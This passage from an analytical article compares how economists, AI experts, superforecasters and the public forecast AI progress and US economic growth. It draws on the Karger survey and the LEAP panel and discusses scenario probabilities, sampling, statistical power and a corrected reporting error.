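- **From use to output.** The example simply assumed growth of 30%. The true figure would depend on how quickly companies could add machines, what displaced workers did next, and whether some scarce input, such as energy or land, held everything else back. A researcher who thought that full adoption would bring growth of only 4% could expect human-level AI in 2047, immediate adoption, and average growth of 3.2% in 2046–2050.
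- **From output to measured GDP.** GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If a family stops paying an accountant $300 and a free program does its taxes instead, spending falls by $300. Real GDP stays the same only if statisticians treat the program as the same service at a lower price. A robot that cooks dinner at home replaces unpaid work that was never in GDP to begin with.

Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated how likely it was that, if human-level AI existed, technological progress worldwide would have become dramatically faster. The median answer was 20% for two years after its arrival and 80% for thirty years after, so the typical researcher did not expect an immediate jump.

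These answers allow a rough estimate of the chance that human-level AI and much faster technological progress will both have arrived by 2050. The averaged curve for human-level AI passes 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. If the chance of much faster progress rises evenly from 20% two years after human-level AI to 80% thirty years after, the estimate is about 25%. It combines medians from separate questions, and faster technological progress isn't the same as faster GDP growth. But it suggests that a typical AI researcher in 2023 could have given 2047 as the date for human-level AI and still had a median growth forecast for 2050 close to the economists'. The 25% chance of much faster progress might have made the same researcher's 90th-percentile forecast several times higher than an economist's.

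## Economists and AI experts answering the same survey

Karger and colleagues asked economists and people who work on AI the same questions about the US economy, including questions about growth that the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were not asked. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and its final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI experts, 27 work at companies that build or apply frontier models, and 25 are policy researchers. Of the economists, 43 study growth and technological change, and 24 study AI. Only two came from the pool of especially well-known economists.

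*Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicted that these forecasts would be "the best set of estimates we have" for some time.

### Eight hours of questions

The survey took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and superforecasters earned $60 an hour. Participants could also win prizes for the best written explanations, but not for accuracy, because nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until then.

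Each economic question came with a definition, the data source that would settle the answer, and usually a chart of past values. Respondents forecast the average yearly growth of US real GDP from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. The GDP chart showed five-year averages, most recently 2.4%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have kept some forecasts too close to past values.

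For GDP growth and labor force participation, respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for their unconditional forecast and for the rapid scenario, and a single best guess for each of the other two scenarios. For TFP, they gave only best guesses. Under the survey's instructions, anyone who thought human economic activity might cease could enter growth of −100%.

The researchers then checked the answers for probable typing errors, such as growth above 30%, and for contradictions. A person who forecasts growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios can't coherently give an unconditional forecast of 5%, because one of the scenarios has to come true. The researchers asked economists, AI experts and superforecasters to reconsider any suspicious answers, but told them to keep the ones that reflected their real views. If a person's unconditional forecast still lay outside the range of their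 three scenario forecasts, the researchers dropped all of that person's answers to the question. For GDP growth, this left 64 economists and 47 AI experts.

These checks could have made the groups look more alike than they are, but they barely changed the medians. Before the checks, the median economist forecast growth of 2.5% for both periods, and the median AI expert forecast 2.6% for the first and 3.0% for the second. After the checks, the AI experts' 2.6% fell to 2.5%, and the other medians stayed the same.

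### Three versions of 2030

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. Karger and colleagues wrote each one as a page of concrete examples, some of which are in the table.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells or fusion-reactor parts, with human assistants | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
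| Freelance programming | Does half of the jobs that take a person about eight hours | Does almost all jobs that take a person up to five days | Does every job at least as well as any human freelancer |
| Writing | Produces respectable short stories | Produces novels that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | Produces a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiates the book and film contracts |
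| Driving | Can't yet drive everywhere a person can | Drives anywhere on the road that a person can | Drives off-road too, and is 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Housework | Loads a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people | Loads one in any US home, as fast as most people | Does the dishes in any home in the world and fixes the plumbing |

AI still progresses in the "slow" scenario. In August 2025, shortly before the survey began, the best AI system succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a professional a little over two hours, according to a quiz on the state of AI in the questionnaire. In the moderate scenario, which would be a drastic change by most standards, a company could replace nearly all of its customer service staff, as long as its customers did not object to dealing with AI.

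An ability counts only if the computing costs no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for the same length of time. If a paralegal earns $30 an hour, a system that spends two hours on a contract can use at most $60 of computing. The system must usually also be at least as reliable as people who do the work for a living. These conditions make the scenarios more relevant to growth than a list of technical feats, because a company would have a financial reason to use any ability that met them.

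Respondents estimated each scenario's probability indirectly, by judging how likely it was that a panel of AI experts, economists and policy researchers, meeting at the end of 2030, would choose it more often than the others as the best match for the world. Someone who expected software to be far more capable than robots had to guess how the panel would weigh the two. When respondents departed from the scenario descriptions, their written explanations most often assumed faster progress in mental work than in robotics, according to Karger and colleagues.

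Respondents also saw predictions that a different group of 361 experts had made in June 2025. On average, that group expected 29.8% of such a panel to choose the slow scenario, 47.9% the moderate one and 22.3% the rapid one.

### Similar odds on AI progress

On average, economists and AI experts give the slow scenario almost the same probability. We would expect economists to give it a far higher probability than AI experts do if they forecast ordinary growth because they doubt that AI will improve much.

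| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Moderate or rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 61% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 55% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 59% |

The superforecasters doubted the rapid scenario more than either expert group did, and the public gave it the highest probability. Economists and AI experts both gave it much less than the earlier group's 22.3%, which they had just read, so they evidently did not simply copy that figure.

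Opinions varied widely within each profession. A quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability of 60% or more, and another quarter gave it 16.5% or less. For economists, the figures were 60% and 16.8%. Whether someone works on AI is therefore a very poor guide to how fast they expect AI to improve by 2030.

The probabilities are also close to those of the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. On that survey's averaged curve, the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030 is a little under 20%, compared with 14% for the rapid scenario among Karger and colleagues' economists and 16% among their AI experts. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, which should be easier than surpassing them at every task, the standard for human-level AI in the 2023 survey. Both groups therefore seem slightly more cautious than the researchers were in 2023. The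 questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the economists' views on AI progress look much closer to those of AI researchers than comparing growth rates with dates would suggest.

### The overall forecasts

The table shows the median unconditional forecasts.

| | Latest figure | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
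| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| TFP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| TFP growth per year, 2045–2049 | | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| LFPR at the start of 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| LFPR at the start of 2050 | | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |

When asked the same question, the median economist and the median AI expert forecast the same GDP growth for the late 2020s, but their forecasts for the late 2040s differ by half a percentage point.

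Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' medians would bring US real GDP to $43.7 trillion in 2050, if growth changes evenly between the two periods. By the same method, the AI experts' medians would make the economy about 6% larger, a difference of roughly $2.7 trillion a year. But an economy growing by 10% a year, the bottom of Amodei's range, would take less than a year to get 6% ahead of an equally large one growing by 2.5%. The typical AI expert in this survey is far closer to the economists than to the best-known optimists in the AI industry.

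The agreement about growth in the late 2020s is only weak evidence that the two groups agree about AI. The GDP forecast covers a period that ends at the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. Even in the rapid scenario, much of the progress could come too late to affect growth in that period, and companies would have had little time to use whatever arrived earlier. Two people who disagree completely about AI could therefore both forecast 2.5% growth. Forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test because they leave fifteen years or more for the abilities in the scenarios to spread and for AI to improve further.

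For that later period, the sample is too small to measure the gap precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 2.1% to 3.0% for economists and from 2.5% to 4.5% for AI experts. The typical AI expert might expect the same growth as the typical economist, or one or two points more.

On jobs, the AI experts were slightly less gloomy than the economists. The median forecast in both groups was 5% unemployment in 2050, below the 10% to 20% that Amodei has suggested AI could cause within five years. The AI experts also forecast a labor force participation rate 1.7 points higher than the economists did, but this difference comes from how the answers were weighted. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of economists who were underrepresented. Without the weights, the median economist's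 forecast for 2050 is 60.0%, the same as the AI experts'. The economists' median GDP growth forecasts are 2.5% with or without the weights.

The table leaves out anyone without a usable forecast for both years. Including those people changes the AI experts' median participation forecasts slightly, to 61.3% and 59.7%.

For the late 2040s, economists expected labor productivity (output per hour) in private business outside farming to grow by 2.5% a year. The AI experts' median was 3.4%, or 3.1% if people with a usable forecast for only one period are included. Either way, the two groups differed more on labor productivity than on GDP growth.

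Both groups expected wealth to become more concentrated, with the richest tenth of households owning 75% of it in 2050, up from 71.2% in 2023. Economists also expected workers' share of output to fall from about 55% to 50%. They expected the median household's inflation-adjusted income to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $93,175 in 2050, or only about 0.5% a year, while the economy grew by 2.5% a year. Population growth explains part of the difference. The rest suggests that many economists who forecast ordinary growth still expected most of the gains to go to people other than the typical household.

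### Why high expectations of AI did not raise the growth forecasts

Economists forecast only 2.5% growth even though they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. In their written explanations, they most often pointed to the time a technology takes to spread. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also mentioned an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. One of them wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first."

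The economists' forecasts of AI use fit this explanation. The median economist expected people to use generative AI in about 10% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and in 40% by 2050. In their view, AI could be an effective collaborator in most fields by 2030 and still go unused in about 90% of working hours.

AI experts gave broadly the same reasons as economists. Members of both professions expected considerable progress in AI but thought it would take a long time to affect output. The groups differed somewhat in emphasis. Karger and colleagues found that AI policy researchers mentioned the risk of an investment bubble more often than any other group, and that superforecasters relied most on past growth rates.

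### Comparison with official forecasts

Both groups were more optimistic than most official forecasters. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% for the late 2020s with nine other forecasts, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the International Monetary Fund. Eight of the nine were between 1.9% and 2.1%, while the White House budget office expected 2.8%.

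The difference is larger for the late 2040s, which only two of the outside forecasts cover. The CBO forecasts growth of 1.3%, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, forecasts 1.6%. (The Karger and colleagues abstract gives the typical long-run forecast as 1.7%.) The median economist in the survey was about one percentage point above these official forecasts, but only half a point below the median AI expert.

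The claim that "economists expect growth of about 2%" probably comes from an official projection or a forecast by bank economists. Comparing that number with an AI expert's forecast of 3.0% would make the disagreement between the professions look about twice as large as it is in this survey.

Some of the outside forecasts are for potential GDP, the amount the economy can produce without overheating, which can differ from actual output in a given year. This could explain part of the difference, but expectations about AI probably explain more. When economists in the survey assumed slow AI progress, their median growth forecast for the late 2020s was 2.0%, in line with the official figures.

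The CBO expects TFP to grow by about 0.8% a year in the late 2020s and 1.1% in the late 2040s. The economists' median forecasts were about 0.4 percentage points higher in both periods. They were 0.2 points above recent TFP growth in the first period and 0.5 points above it in the second. Computers and the internet arguably added about 0.65 points in the late 1990s, so the typical economist seems to have expected AI to raise productivity growth roughly as much as the earlier boom did, but later and for longer.

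The economists differed most from the CBO on labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work. The CBO expects a rate of 62.1% in the late 2040s, almost the same as today, while the median economist expected 58.3% by 2050. With today's adult population of about 270 million, the difference is about ten million people. The economists still expected higher GDP than the CBO does, despite the smaller workforce.

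### Disagreement within each group

Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasts vary more within each group than between groups. The table shows the range of the middle half of each group's forecasts for growth in the late 2040s, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters.

| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | Middle half of economists | Middle half of AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic case (10th percentile) | −0.5% to 1.0% | 0.0% to 2.5% |
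| Best guess (50th percentile) | 2.0% to 3.0% | 2.1% to 5.5% |
| Optimistic case (90th percentile) | 4.0% to 6.9% | 4.0% to 10.0% |

For best guesses, the range is 3.4 points wide among AI experts and 1 point wide among economists, while the two medians are half a point apart. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 2.1% or less, which is below the economists' median. A quarter of the economists expected at least 3.0%, the AI experts' median. It would therefore not be surprising if an economist picked at random from this survey expected faster growth than an AI expert picked at random.

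But the conclusion fits the AI experts much better than the economists, who agree with one another fairly closely. In the table, the two groups differ mainly in their higher forecasts. Their lower quartiles are almost the same, but a quarter of the AI experts had a best guess of 5.5% or more, while three-quarters of the economists were at 3.0% or below. A quarter of the AI experts also saw at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Comparing averages would therefore probably show a larger gap.

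The researchers also measured the spread by combining every respondent's full range of possible outcomes into one distribution for each group. For GDP growth in the late 2040s, the standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically lie from the average, was 2.2 points for economists and 2.3 points for AI experts. When they put the two groups together, it was also 2.2. If economists and AI experts had held two clearly separate sets of views, the combined spread would have been larger than the spread within either group. (A variance decomposition, which splits the spread by source, suggests that most of the disagreement among economists concerns AI's effects on the economy rather than its rate of progress.)

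This calculation understates the most optimistic forecasts. To stop a few extreme answers from dominating the result, Karger and colleagues treated any growth above 10% as 10%, and some experts had forecast well above that. An AI expert who shared Aschenbrenner's expectation of 30% growth would have counted the same as one who expected 10%.

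## A monthly panel that includes both professions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has separate groups for university computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Karger and colleagues' survey had no separate group for university computer scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose staff also worked on the Karger survey, has sent the panel new questions roughly every month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years.

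### Who joined

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

| Group | Number | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, and ten are among the 200 most cited authors in AI |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
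| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors, and 30 are at top-50 economics institutions |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Many work at organizations such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI |

To recruit computer scientists, the institute invited the most cited AI authors in a publications database, younger researchers with many citations, and lead authors whose papers reviewers had rated highest at two leading conferences. It drew industry staff from lists of contributors to frontier models and from the AI companies that had raised the most money. Panelists could also recommend colleagues, which added 172 invitations.

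About one in twelve of the computer scientists and economists on the recruitment lists took part, as did one in nine of the policy researchers, but only one in 29 of the industry staff. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited and 8% of those who responded. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties. They weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances and found that their results hardly changed. But weighting doesn't enlarge the sample, and LEAP's results for staff of the five best-known companies are based on about 20 people.

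### Prizes for accuracy

Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys. Karger and colleagues had no way to reward accuracy, but LEAP's organizers offer prizes for it. They use "proper scoring rules," under which people do best on average by stating what they really believe. Under the best-known rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%.

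The first questions came due at the end of 2025, while others run to 2040 or beyond. Murphy and colleagues hope to learn whether people who do well on the early questions hold different views about the distant ones. In an earlier forecasting project, some of the same researchers found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs. If that holds for LEAP, the early scores will not help anyone choose between a forecast of 2.5% growth in 2050 and a forecast of 10%.

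The panel did poorly on one early forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

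### Forecasts from the first three waves

The first three waves, in the summer and autumn of 2025, covered AI progress in general, AI in science, and adoption. The table gives some of the experts' forecasts, with the four professions combined.

| Forecast | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours that use generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% |
| US electricity that goes to AI, 2040 | 12% | 8% to 20% |
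| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |
| Sales of new drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% |
| Change in the number of US white-collar jobs, 2025–2030 | +2% | −4% to +5% |

(The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved when the panel answered.) The experts expect white-collar jobs to grow by well under the 6.8% that the recent trend would give, but Murphy and colleagues did not ask how much of the slowdown they attributed to AI.

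The panel also rated AI's importance by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies much as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. On average, the experts gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least a "technology of the century," like electricity or the car, and a 32% chance that it would be at least a "technology of the millennium," like the printing press.

The middle halves in the table are wide, but Murphy and colleagues found no sign that economists fill the lower end and AI company staff the upper. On the Millennium Prize question, for instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that all four professions gave similar forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040. The institute concludes in its launch post that the results cast doubt on the popular belief that economists are skeptical of AI progress and company staff are optimistic about it.

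However, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected people to use generative AI in about 10% of working hours in 2030, while the median LEAP expert expected 18%. The two surveys' questions were similar but may not have been identical, and LEAP's panelists saw a starting value of 2%, which later research revised upward. Economists also make up only a fifth of LEAP's experts, so they could have given lower answers than the other experts without moving the combined median much.

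### How large a difference the tests could find

Murphy and colleagues chose 68 forecasts, from 14 questions, for which it was clear whether a higher or lower number meant more AI progress. They left out employment forecasts because it is unclear whether faster progress would mean more jobs or fewer. None of the 14 questions concerned economic growth, so the finding that the professions agree applies to AI's abilities and use, and is little evidence of whether they agree about GDP.

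Murphy and colleagues compared each of the six pairs of professions on 68 forecasts, making 408 comparisons. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher than the other's, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 comparisons, or 7.8%. If the four professions held identical views, the test would still produce false positives about 5% of the time, or in about 20 comparisons. Murphy and colleagues consider 32 similar to what chance would produce.

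That is a little generous, because if the 408 comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more significant results only about once in a hundred times. But the comparisons aren't independent. The same people gave several percentiles for several years on each question, so one group with unusually high answers to a single question can produce a cluster of significant results. The count is compatible with either no real differences or a few.

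The more serious limit is the small number of people. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the experts into four groups makes differences harder to detect, but don't say how large a difference would have to be for them to detect it. We can estimate this from the second wave, which included 60 economists and 63 computer scientists. The usual measure of the gap between two groups is Cliff's delta, which compares every possible pair of one person from each group. It is the share of pairs in which the person from the first group gives the higher forecast, minus the share in which the person from the second group does. It is 0 when neither group tends to give higher forecasts, and 1 when everyone in the first group gives a higher forecast than everyone in the second.

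With groups of this size, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a delta of 0.29 between computer scientists and economists. LEAP's experts and the general public differed by that much on work hours, where their medians were 18% and 10%. The test would miss a delta half as large about 70% of the time. We can fairly conclude that the two professions don't differ greatly in their views of AI, but the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

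### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

The same paper contained an error about the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the questionnaire had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

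Two panelists can predict the same share of votes for a scenario while disagreeing about how likely it is, so a predicted share shouldn't be read as a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that the rapid scenario won't be the best match but expects 25% of the panel to choose it anyway. Another gives it a 40% chance of being the best match, and expects 55% of the panel to choose it in that case and 5% otherwise. The second panelist's expected share is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 5% = 25%, so both write down 25%.

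Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the problem in November 2025, and a writer called titotal discussed it with the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute corrected both the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, its post on the forum. Titotal then published a full explanation of how the questionnaire's wording had led to the error. In the revised text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Copies with the old wording are still online, so other people may keep repeating the "23% chance".

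The correction affects comparisons between surveys most. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would receive the most votes, so their economists' average of 14% for the rapid scenario doesn't measure the same thing as LEAP's 23%.

Comparisons between professions within LEAP are safer, since everyone answered the same question. But asking people to predict a vote could make the professions look more alike. An economist who privately dismisses rapid progress should still predict some votes for it, knowing that computer scientists and company staff will vote too, and a company researcher who is sure of rapid progress should allow for the skeptics. At least two of the 14 questions in the comparison of professions asked for predictions about the panel's opinions. Most of the others, such as those on work hours and electricity, will be settled by outside data, so they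 don't have this problem.

### Growth and jobs, by profession

LEAP's organizers asked panelists about the economy from 9 February to 2 March 2026. Karger and colleagues published the answers in an appendix to their paper, with separate figures for 54 economists, 51 computer scientists, and 126 "AI experts," a group that combines industry and policy staff.

| LEAP, February 2026 (medians) | Economists | Computer scientists | Industry and policy |
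|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid scenario | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Middle half of GDP forecasts, 2050 | 2.2% to 3.4% | 2.2% to 5.0% | 2.5% to 5.0% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| GDP growth in 2050 if progress is rapid | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid | 55% | 50% | 52% |

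The computer scientists considered the rapid scenario less likely than any other group did, including the economists. The typical member of every group expected growth of 3% in 2050, slightly faster than today and far below any threshold for transformative growth.

The professions differ at the high end of their forecasts. A quarter of the computer scientists and a quarter of the industry and policy staff expected growth of at least 5% in 2050, while three-quarters of the economists expected 3.4% or less. The AI experts and economists in Karger and colleagues' own survey differed in the same way.

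A rank test would rarely pick up such a gap. If two groups had identical forecasts in their lower three-quarters, but everyone in the top quarter of one group was above everyone in the top quarter of the other, only pairs with both people from the top quarters would add to the difference. Those are a sixteenth of all pairs, so Cliff's delta would be 0.06, however extreme the optimists' forecasts were. With about 60 people in each group, the Mann–Whitney test would detect the difference only about one time in ten. LEAP's comparisons could therefore show no significant difference between two professions even if one contained nearly all the people who expect an economic explosion.

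The groups' forecasts also differ when they assume that AI progress will be rapid. In that case, the median economist expected 3.0% growth in 2030, the median industry or policy respondent 4.0%, and the median computer scientist 5.0%. The exact figures are unreliable because the samples are small and the forecasts vary widely. The middle half of the computer scientists' forecasts, for example, ranged from 3.5% to 9.3%. Still, the computer scientists expected the most growth from rapid progress, even though they were the group that thought it least likely.

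### Two samples compared

The February wave used the same scenarios and economic measures as Karger and colleagues' survey, so comparing the two also shows how much the results depend on who took part. The table gives medians.

| | Economists, Karger survey | Economists, LEAP | AI experts, Karger survey | AI experts, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario | 40% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Rapid scenario | 10% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
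| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

LEAP's economists gave the rapid scenario a figure twice as high, but their growth forecast was the same for 2030 and only half a percentage point higher for 2050. Even the difference in participation may be due only to the weights that Karger and colleagues applied to their economists.

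Karger and colleagues suggest that the samples may have differed in composition, or that the dates mattered. Their survey opened four months before LEAP's February wave, so some of their respondents had seen less AI progress when they answered. The form of the question may also have mattered. If LEAP kept the wording of its first wave, its panelists were again predicting shares of votes, and an unlikely scenario can get a fair number of votes without winning. LEAP's answers do cluster as vote shares would. The middle half of its economists put the slow scenario between 15% and 40%, compared with 17% and 60% in the other survey. The question's form could explain part of the higher figure for rapid progress, but it explains less well why the figure for slow progress fell to 25%, below an even three-way split.

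The growth forecasts barely moved because shifting some probability from slow to rapid AI progress has little effect on expected growth. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist expected growth in 2050 of 2.0% after slow progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one adds 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.15 points, to expected growth. An economist with these views who rounds forecasts to the nearest half point could double the odds of rapid progress without changing their forecast. The AI experts expected 2.6% and 5.3%, so the same shift would add about 0.27 points.

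The agreement between the surveys suggests that the results don't depend much on which people were sampled. It is weaker evidence that the method is sound, because overlapping teams wrote both questionnaires, used similar recruitment lists, and showed respondents background data on the questions. If that data pulled forecasts toward past values in one survey, it probably did so in the other.

### AGI dates and AI's expected importance

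In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the organizers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined it as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This standard is easier to meet than the one for human-level AI in the surveys of AI researchers.

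The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If so, the median expert's date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The widely quoted date of 2050 therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and the date by which AGI is as likely as not is around 2057. (This treats the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them.)

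The institute's summary of the wave combines the four professions, so it does not show whether computer scientists expect AGI sooner than economists do. Superforecasters gave 2047, slightly earlier than the experts. They also expected AI to succeed sooner at programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Their median date for an 80% success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In the first three waves, when superforecasters disagreed with the experts, they were usually more cautious.

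The eighth wave also repeated the question about AI's importance by 2040, nine months after the panel first answered it. Among the experts who took part both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century and 9 for a technology of the millennium. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. Overall, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a further wave on catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding.

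A rating of 8 can be consistent with a growth forecast of 2.5% or 3%. Electricity is one of the scale's examples of a technology of the century, and it spread through the leading economies during a century in which their output per person grew by about 2% a year. A panelist who expects AI to matter as much as electricity did may expect it to keep growth at its usual rate. In the eighth wave, the experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI would be something bigger: 24% for a technology of the millennium and 11% for one on a level with the rise of humans.

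## How the choice of respondents and the form of the question change the answers

The typical economist and the typical AI expert agree closely in both Karger and colleagues' survey and LEAP, but this may be partly because the two surveys share methods. In October 2026, Anthropic published a survey of different people, with different questions, that led to two growth figures, one about twice as high and the other about seven times as high.

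### Who completed the Karger survey

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. They then removed 26 people who didn't meet the study's definitions of the expert groups, 21 of them from the economist group.

| Group | Invited | Completed | Share who completed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2,063 or more | 90 | 4.4% or less | 69 |
| AI company staff | 2,209 or fewer | 30 | 1.4% or more | 27 |
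| AI policy researchers | 594 or fewer | 27 | 4.5% or more | 25 |
| Superforecasters | 54 | 38 | 70% | 38 |
| General public | 1,395 | 401 | 29% | 401 |

(Some experts were on more than one recruitment list, so the table gives limits for the three expert groups.)

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who answer think like those who don't. But when so few people answer, a small difference in willingness to respond can reverse the result. Suppose 600 of 1,000 company staff expect very fast growth and 400 don't. If 1% of the first group and 2% of the second complete the survey, the researchers get six answers from optimists and eight from skeptics. The overall response rate is 1.4%, as in the table, and the median respondent is a skeptic even though most of the staff are not.

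Nobody knows whether differences in who chose to take part skewed the results, or in which direction. The survey was long, and it probably paid less than many engineers at leading AI companies earn. Engineers who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years might have been too busy to take part, or might have been especially keen to put their view on record.

Karger and colleagues could partly correct for such problems among the economists because they had public information about everyone they invited. About 60% of the economists who took part worked in Europe, compared with 41% of those invited. Weighting the responses to correct for differences in continent and years of experience made the growth forecasts slightly more conservative overall.

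The weights do not adjust for what the economists study. Specialists in the economics of AI made up 22% of the people invited but 35% of the participants, while well-known economists made up 11% of the people invited but only 3% of the participants. Economists who work on AI probably expect more from it than their colleagues do. If so, a better balanced sample might have forecast slightly less growth, which would have widened the gap between economists and AI experts.

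Karger and colleagues did not weight the AI experts' answers because the group was too small. They say the results describe the people they recruited and should not be read as the views of AI experts in general. The mix of professions matters most here. The researchers sent almost four times as many invitations to company staff as to policy researchers, but nearly equal numbers of each took part. Almost half of the "AI expert" answers therefore come from people who study AI policy rather than build AI.

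How much this matters depends on where the experts with high growth forecasts worked. Of the 47 AI experts with usable growth forecasts, about 12 expected growth of at least 5.5% a year in the late 2040s. If all 12 worked at companies, close to half of the company staff held that view, and a sample with the same mix as the invitations would probably have had a median well above 3.0%. If the same share of each profession held that view, the mix made no difference. LEAP's 126 industry and policy respondents had the same median of 3.0%, so the result probably doesn't depend on who happened to be among the 52. But that median also combines the two professions, so it doesn't show whether their forecasts differ.

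### A chart of past growth next to the question

The chart beside the growth question, which ended at 2.4%, may also have made the groups' answers more similar. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on that number, meaning that they started from it and adjusted too little.

The public's answers are the best reason to suspect that the chart influenced the forecasts. In LEAP's February 2026 wave, the median growth forecast for the late 2020s among 706 members of the public was 2.5%, within 0.1 percentage points of the economists' median. Most members of the public do not follow growth statistics, so it would be surprising if they had arrived at the economists' forecast independently. The simplest explanation is that they read the number off the chart and saw no strong reason to change it.

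However, respondents evidently did depart from the chart's figures when they had a reason to. When they assumed rapid AI progress, the public's median for the late 2020s rose to 3.5% and the AI experts' to 3.7%. For the late 2040s, the AI experts' median in that scenario was 5.3%, more than twice the latest figure on the chart. Respondents may still have changed their answers less than they would have without seeing the chart.

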